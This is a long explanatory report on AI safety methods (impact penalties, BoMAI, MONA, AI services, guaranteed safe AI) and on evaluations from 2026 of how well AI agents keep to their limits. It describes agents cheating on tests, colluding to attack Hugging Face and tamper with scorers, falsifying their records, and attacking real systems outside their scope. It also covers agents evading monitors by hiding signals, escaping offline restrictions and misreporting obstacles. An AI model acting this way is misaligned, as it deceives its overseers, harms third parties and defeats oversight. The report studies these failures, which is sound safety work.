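The stepwise baseline stops an agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also removes the incentive to prevent some harm from the agent's earlier actions. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce that penalty.

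In later work, Krakovna and others proposed allowing all such undoing but rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would keep the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing might also outweigh the penalty for new side effects. Many tasks also have no final state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate consequences of the completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from changes it made along the way, which it may undo. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

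Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. If an agent driving a car lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. With that crash as the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to specify it for this particular task, which would make the penalty less general.

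### When every action has a large impact

In a chaotic environment, any movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that can't predict this ignores it, but one with a very detailed model of the world may find that every action leads to a very different future. Suppose these effects add 100 to the impact of plans A and B. The agent now picks plan A when λ is below about 0.09 and does nothing when λ is higher. It never picks plan B, because B's impact of 102 is only slightly lower than A's 108.

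Making the agent worse at prediction would also make it worse at noticing real side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse descriptions hide many irrelevant details, but Lindner and colleagues point out that differences in the weather can show up even in a coarse description. An advanced system might also change how it represents the world, and the designers would then no longer control the level of detail.

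A more promising remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single predicted futures. If random disturbances already make next month's weather uncertain, the agent's movements barely change the probability of rain. SafeLife's final score does something similar by comparing cell densities over 1,000 steps, although the researchers use it only for testing. Averaging still doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. An agent that could predictably cause either rain or a hurricane would need another reason to treat them differently.

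### Impact through other agents

An agent may avoid much of the penalty if other agents do the work. Suppose an agent with a stepwise baseline builds a helper that pursues the task without any penalty. The helper then keeps working whether or not the agent acts, so its effects appear on both sides of the comparison and add nothing to the agent's penalty. The agent is penalised only for building the helper, and only for the effects that the penalty takes into account at that moment. Under AUP, even these may add no penalty if the helper leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. If designers instead compare the world with one where the agent never ran, the helper's effects keep counting, but the agent again has a reason to undo its task.

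Separate systems can also do harm together. A thousand irrigation systems that each take a thousandth of a river's water will drain it, even though each has only a tiny impact. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could address this by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem.

They also use such indifference to get a large beneficial impact from cautious systems. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate and cares only about the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. Both AIs are in fact running, so the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can see each other, because each would then have to act as if the other AI it sees were not there.

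### Whether impact can be defined without values

An impact penalty would be most useful if designers could define impact without saying what people value. AUP's success with random goals is the best evidence that they can. In the gridworld with the crate, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because the ability to achieve one goal is often correlated with the ability to achieve others. Paint on a factory floor, for example, obstructs every goal that requires a clean floor, probably including the designers' actual goal.

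Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty needs some notion of value. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised by the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases a kilogram of poison per tonne of product, another releases five kilograms of oxygen, and both are equally productive. The AI prefers the reaction that releases poison at every penalty weight λ above zero, and raising λ far enough only makes it shut the plant down.

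A defender of AUP can reply that the mass of waste is a bad measure. Poison would interfere with many goals, unlike oxygen, so AUP might choose correctly without being told which substance is toxic. Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP's auxiliary goals can reflect such differences, but they think designers would have to choose those goals well, which brings back the difficulty of specifying what matters.

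The experiments support the defender only for certain kinds of harm. A crate in a corner limits what the agent can do later, whereas poison that drifts downriver may not. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their SafeLife paper that an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals may not reflect its distant effects. Random goals can't solve this problem if they all concern things near the agent.

Lindner and colleagues also object that a neutral penalty discourages good side effects. If the plant could capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it would still be penalised for doing so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) likewise treats side effects as a stand-in for harm to others and says there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes. This objection matters less to designers who only want to keep true value above a floor, since a missed benefit leaves the world no worse than before.

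Even a neutral penalty assumes that the present world is already fairly good by human standards, so that a random change is more likely to harm than to help. This assumption is reasonable for a tidy house but not for a burning building. Armstrong and Levinstein also want their measures to cover the things people may care about, and the overseers in the MACHIAVELLI experiment score harm and honesty directly.

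Designers may still need to say much less about values than a full specification would. A list of toxic substances would solve the problem at the chemical plant, and it is far shorter than a description of everything people care about. But to write that list, the designers have to realise beforehand that the waste is the danger.

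## Short horizons, closed domains and checked specifications

Designers who don't know which harms to penalise can leave the objective crude and instead limit what the system has a reason or the means to affect. A system that gains nothing from the future state of the world has no reason to seize resources now, even if its objective omits nearly everything people value.

### An agent in a sealed room

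*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

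The agent chooses actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. Its text can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act on it until he leaves the room. By then, the rewards for that episode are fixed, so taking over a bank or a power station wouldn't increase them. An ordinary reward maximiser would have a good reason to attempt such a takeover, because control of the outside world would let it secure its reward indefinitely.

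Cohen and colleagues try to close a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and its experience fits two accounts equally well. The reward may be the number the operator enters, or the number the computer's memory holds after the operator has left. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always matched. But an agent that believed the second account would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that eventually changed the stored number.

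The agent therefore gives each possible model of the world a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the operator's entry is the reward can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. A model in which later tampering matters has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory, so it starts with a lower weight. As with the ideal imitator's longer programs, experience can't close this gap while both models predict equally well.

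Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a model in which its effects on the outside world do not influence its current rewards. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over during some episodes so that the agent can learn.

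The safety theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. To meet the second condition, the agent might have to consider every computable world, so nobody can run the algorithm. The most doubtful assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous belief needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues support this with a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the above-median agents used more memory in larger environments. This is weak evidence for a claim about every accurate model, since one exception would break the proof.

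The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Lowering β makes dangerous models less likely in the long run, but it favours models too small to describe the room properly. The agent may therefore need more episodes to find the true model. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it could form elaborate plans for the outside world. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal.

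An agent with no interest in the outside world can still give bad advice, because it earns reward for convincing the operator and so may deceive him. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a faulty answer afterwards and send in better-informed operators. Their argument is reasonable for a mistaken proof, but less so for advice whose faults appear only after a country has followed it. The sealed room also makes good answers harder to recognise. Nobody can run a clinical trial before the door opens, so the operator has to judge a proposed cancer treatment by the argument for it.

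### Approval in place of long-term reward

An operator who rewards a promising treatment before anyone has tried it supplies the foresight that the agent's objective lacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the same idea to train agents, under the name *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

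immediate reward + expected later rewards

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

The overseer gives approval by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing its outcome. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only steps that look useful to the overseer.

MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, none of which is enough on its own. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the thorough ones. Under MONA, both kinds of test score 0.9, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier.

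Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using ten random seeds for each method. They rewarded valid and correct tests but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. Ordinary training produced overly simple tests and a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

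In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality 100 per cent. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, so that it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The monitor detected almost none of this. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this agent's performance but hardly affected that of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

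The third environment was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent could push in both boxes if it first blocked the camera with one of them. This increased its total reward as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps.

The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, a one-step agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, but some intermediate horizon still gave good results without hacking. The safe range of horizons therefore depended on the quality of the approval, and it was easy to find in this case because anyone can see when a box is blocking a camera.

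Approval must be independent of results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because this led the fixed copy to make more profitable decisions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high.

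MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm, which may mean very small steps for a highly capable system. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's current approval. MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks, but a model may have learned them elsewhere.

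MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans that overseers can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so giving up the move would weaken the agent's play without making the agent any safer. With a flawed reward, a plan that overseers can't understand might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggest it mainly for future systems whose failures people may be unable to detect.

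### Services in place of agents

A Go program can search extremely hard without doing harm, because it can only place stones. *Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, compares such systems to electricity, which could do great damage outside its wires but reliably stays inside them. The group hopes people will learn to confine optimisation just as reliably, though this is still a hypothesis. Farquhar and colleagues note that engineers can set safe operating limits for an agent that manages a data centre. They think such limits suit well-understood environments, where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any particular outcome. The boundary is less clear for a system that gives advice, because people act on its advice in the wider world.

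In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that limited systems, which he calls *services*, could together do everything people want from general AI. LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines a service as a system that does a particular task with limited resources, in a limited time, and with limited results.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the fact that AI systems come from research and development. This work consists of tasks, and services can automate more and more of them until they can develop a new service for almost any task that comes up. If the owner of an email program needs help with invoices, for example, one service could design another to handle them. The whole collection is then as flexible as a general agent, although no single system in it has to pursue open-ended goals. The services can also supply agents, as one product among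 many.

A common objection is that people can turn services back into an agent by combining them. Suppose a short script repeatedly requests the next step towards making as much money as possible from one service and sends it to another to carry out. Each round lasts an hour and spends at most $100, but the script never finishes and can spend $876,000 in a year. Limiting the individual services is therefore not enough unless someone also limits the script.

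Critics also point to market demand for agents. Even if services could supply all the goods and software an economy needs, somebody who wants more money would pay for an agent that earns it with little supervision. If such agents are profitable, companies have a reason to build them.

In later writing, Drexler replies that large projects, such as developing a drug, involve many skills over a long time and need clear accountability. Merging the planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would have drawbacks and do little to simplify the project. The same capable model could fill several of these roles if they stay separate. This argument is convincing for a drug company, where regulators and managers want to see who decided what, but less so for a private user who would rather not approve every step. People may still build general agents, even though Drexler gives good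 reasons to think they are unnecessary.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Anyone who limits a system also needs to know whether the limit will hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone can't show this with enough confidence for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

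"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a family of approaches, called *guaranteed safe AI*, with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and where that description is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. For a machine that makes DNA, it might forbid making the DNA of certain pathogens. Assuming the world model is correct, a *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

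The AI system can remain opaque, because the verifier only has to prove what the system will and won't do. Proofs of this kind currently take experts a lot of work, but other AI systems might learn to find them. A program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof, so people don't have to trust, or even understand, the system that found it. Like a bounded goal, the specification must also be one that a system can satisfy completely.

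The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a system proven safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A correct proof can therefore give little assurance about a long task.

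### Whether simple constraints are enough

Dalrymple thinks a specification could be much easier to write than a complete objective, even though human values are hard to formalise. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published in 2022 under the name davidad, proposed the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). According to this hypothesis, people can understand and write down a set of constraints that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and a system could satisfy them all with high probability. Dalrymple has since replaced the rest of this early plan with a research programme.

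One of his analogies is that people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Constraints might similarly prevent disaster without describing a good life. Values can still be complex, because the constraints set such a low minimum standard. They would work like the clinic's 25-hour minimum for follow-up.

Dalrymple's optimism rests largely on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising *boundaries*, such as the one between a person and the surrounding world. A rule against crossing people's boundaries would forbid violence without needing a theory of ethics. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes his view that such rules could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary. He also points out that laws have greatly reduced harm by defining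 unacceptable conduct more and more formally.

This evidence makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't test it. Laws work partly because judges interpret them and because most people share the values behind them. The sound limit works in a concert hall, where loudness is the main danger to hearing. A system that could also prescribe medicines might damage people's hearing without any loud sound, since some drugs are toxic to the ear. Whether a short list of constraints is enough therefore depends on what the system can do. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* also includes the objection that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that simple stand-ins for harm may fail under strong optimisation, so a specification may have to be highly accurate.

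davidad wants a system to satisfy its constraints in every one of a large set of world models, in the hope that any harmful trick would be visible in at least one of them. If the set is too small, a trick may get through. If it is too large, no useful plan may pass. A commenter under his post thinks that much of the difficulty lies here and that a small worked example should be possible. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce one.

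### Modelling a complicated world

Another objection is that the world is too chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI system could take over the world only by making complicated plans that reliably work, and that it couldn't make such plans if nothing could predict the world that well. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

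The argument about takeovers shows that accurate prediction may be possible, but not that people could build or understand a model that provides it. It also doesn't cover accidents, which can happen without a reliable plan. Including uncertainty avoids overstating the guarantee, but may leave it too weak to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier could avoid predicting people exactly by checking every behaviour in a set of possible ones. But if that set includes pedestrians who may step into the road at any moment, a car may pass only if it hardly moves.

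Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was to be the largest practical test of these ideas. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI was advancing so quickly that the programme would stop investing in specialised systems to use its tools and would broaden the tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the part meant to develop a general workflow as cancelled, and ARIA reallocated the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models.

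In 2026, the programme changed leadership and turned towards applications, with ARIA expecting to start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in both fields already write formal specifications for some products, so success there would be useful but would not show whether simple constraints are enough for an AI system that acts freely in the world.

### Operating ranges for automated vehicles

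Makers of automated vehicles already declare each vehicle's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions it is built to handle, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a car that must follow a full set of rules within its domain, while monitors check during the journey that its assumptions still hold. If thick fog sets in, a backup system takes over. It follows a smaller set of core rules and assumes less about the surroundings.

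Engineers can then test the car under the declared conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles without an intervention would show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Over three million miles, that chance falls to 5 per cent. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars.

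This approach is possible because sensors can measure most of the relevant conditions, and because a car can do little except steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers also know roughly what a crash is, even if they can't define harm in general. When conditions change, the car can usually slow down and pull over. An AI agent that runs a company's accounts may not be able to stop as safely, since abandoning the payroll halfway through could do more harm than finishing it.

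## How well current AI agents keep to the limits they are given

An automated car can measure most of the conditions that define its operating range. An AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, usually gets written limits and a test of whether it has succeeded. The people who deploy it rely on it to read those limits as they intended and to keep to them. In 2026, several organisations measured how often agents do so, and some agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

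When an agent does something people didn't want, the objective may be at fault because the instructions and the test allowed too much. The agent may also have ignored a clearly stated limit, or the testers may have set up the environment wrongly, for example by assigning an impossible task. Only a faulty objective is direct evidence about whether simple objectives are safe. An agent that ignores a clear limit shows instead that training produced a system that pursues something other than what people told it to. Many of the cases from 2026 involve more than one of these faults.

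### Passing the test without doing the task

Cybersecurity evaluations often have a precise test of success. The agent has to find a *flag*, a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network, and a script can check whether it has submitted the right one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also sets rules about what agents may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an attempt to cheat whenever an agent goes outside the scope of its task, or breaks an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The news site The Decoder reports the rates of attempted cheating.

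| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another language model to find the attempts and it probably missed some. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks that how developers train a model also matters. Even at the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent per run, ten runs would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one attempt if the runs were independent.

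When AISI later asked the models about their conduct, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. Clearer rules might have helped in those cases. In other cases, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

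A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model went onto the open internet and tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from there, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

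| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. But the same runs produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether passes obtained by cheating count. A developer who trained or selected models by the raw pass rate would reward a good deal of cheating.

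METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies that the task disallows. An agent that exploits a bug no instruction mentions has found a gap in the objective, as the email program did when it deleted the inbox, while an agent that uses a disallowed strategy has ignored a limit. METR combines the two, so its estimates don't show how much cheating better instructions would prevent, though it believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

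### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity problems from a collection called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

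Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. METR understands that this would have been enough to pass. But the agents expected that a model would also check each agent's record to confirm that it had found the flag in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. METR judges that this was a more important motive for the attack than stealing the answers.

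OpenAI had not included the second check, but if agents can fake the flag, an obvious improvement is to require evidence that they found it honestly. In this case, agents worked on faking that evidence merely because they expected the requirement. A stricter test therefore helps only if agents can't interfere with the evidence it relies on. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify some entries, though only in small trials.

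The test was partly to blame, because an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass, but the barriers between agents also failed. Better wording would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

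Some agents also ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempt, to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have no reason to do this, even if it had little chance left of passing. METR attributes the agents' cooperation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Nobody had written cooperation into the objective, so an analysis of the objective alone could not have predicted it. METR did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, and it had to rely on AI models that were often unreliable for much of the reading.

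OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a controlled test that the company later built from the same collection of problems. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding evaluation systems, where an agent was not supposed to look but could get the flag with considerable effort. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on these systems in 55.4 per cent of runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the tasks legitimately.

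OpenAI meant this to test whether a model recognises an unstated limit. It had penalised cheating on other tasks when training Astra but had not built training tasks to match this test, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised. OpenAI warns that two planted targets in unusually hard problems provide little evidence about other settings.

### Written limits on scope

AISI's own testing led to a smaller incident in July. Agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during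 cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. Unless the prompt also said that anything unlisted was forbidden, it left open whether the agents could attack other systems. A prompt with that gap would be partly at fault, although few people would take permission to attack three simulated networks as permission to attack strangers' systems.

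A misconfigured environment can also cause a breach. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). An agent authorised to attack every machine in the test could have followed its instructions exactly and still broken into a real company, so the case is weak evidence about either the objective or the model's obedience.

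In September, AISI published results from a fully simulated test, again with the cyber classifiers off. The test measured how often agents completed a *supply-chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that other people use) against targets outside the scope of their task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

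The comparison needs some care because AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* points out, and a small sample can miss a rare behaviour. With 50 runs, for example, a model that attacks 5 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of never attacking. The rates also count only completed attacks, so a less capable model might try just as often but have a lower rate because more of its attempts fail.

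Help Net Security reports that AISI then tightened the instructions to authorise work only on a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Of these tests, this one comes closest to distinguishing a poorly specified limit from an ignored one. If "occasionally" means less often than before, the original wording explains some of the attacks, but it can't explain those that continued under the stricter wording. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

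Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply was a weakness in the test, but users who leave an agent to work overnight may create the same situation, in which asking doesn't protect people because nobody is there to answer.

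AISI regards the agents' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The rate would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in the real world, but AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks there too. An agent that keeps to its scope only when it believes the consequences are real is unsafe if it mistakes real systems for simulated ones, and in Anthropic's misconfigured test, agents that were supposed to be in a closed exercise could reach real systems.

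### What developers measure before release

A *system card* is a developer's published report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the model tended to go beyond the user's intent more than GPT-5.5 did. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes several tests for this behavior, which OpenAI ran without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

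| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a second model that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks systems that hold a planted flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. Most of the warnings in the second test were about low-stakes matters.

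These results seem to contradict AISI's. OpenAI found Astra much more obedient than Sol, while AISI found that Astra completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI stated in its launch announcement that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the announcement for giving these figures but leaving out independent findings such as AISI's.

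Both sets of results may be correct. In the tests with blocked commands and warnings, the run starts just after the agent meets the barrier, so the limit is hard to overlook. In AISI's simulation, the agent has to apply a written scope to targets it comes across during a longer attack. A rate of zero in one situation therefore doesn't establish a safe operating range for another, and a model can improve on the first kind of test while getting worse on the second.

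Low rates of misbehaviour are also harder to interpret when a model may know that someone is testing it. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved far less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

In the most realistic test in the card, OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But the flags depend on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the improvement could therefore come from less revealing reasoning rather than better conduct. The planted-flag test is less open to this doubt because it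 checks for attacks on particular systems.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and misreported its own actions more than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation (NDTV Profit, *GPT-6.1 Astra*). Training a model not to give up on hard tasks may also make it less ready to stop at a barrier.

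Around the same time, an agent in training got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. This was a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That delay may be acceptable when an agent is talking to a chatbot, but it would be far too long if the agent were deleting files.

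OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The card's findings partly support this, since a user who doesn't hear about an obstacle can't ask how the agent got round it.

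### Written rules and trained judgement

OpenAI gives its models explicit rules and also trains them to judge for themselves what people would accept. It trains them on a wide range of examples of how to apply its Model Spec, a document that sets out how they should behave, and on what common sense looks like when an agent acts for someone. This training is meant to produce judgement that carries over to situations nobody has foreseen. For actions with serious consequences, OpenAI adds a written *confirmation policy*, which states when an agent must get the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages.

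OpenAI tested its models with and without this policy in simulated office work. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the share of unwanted outcomes.

| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
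| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

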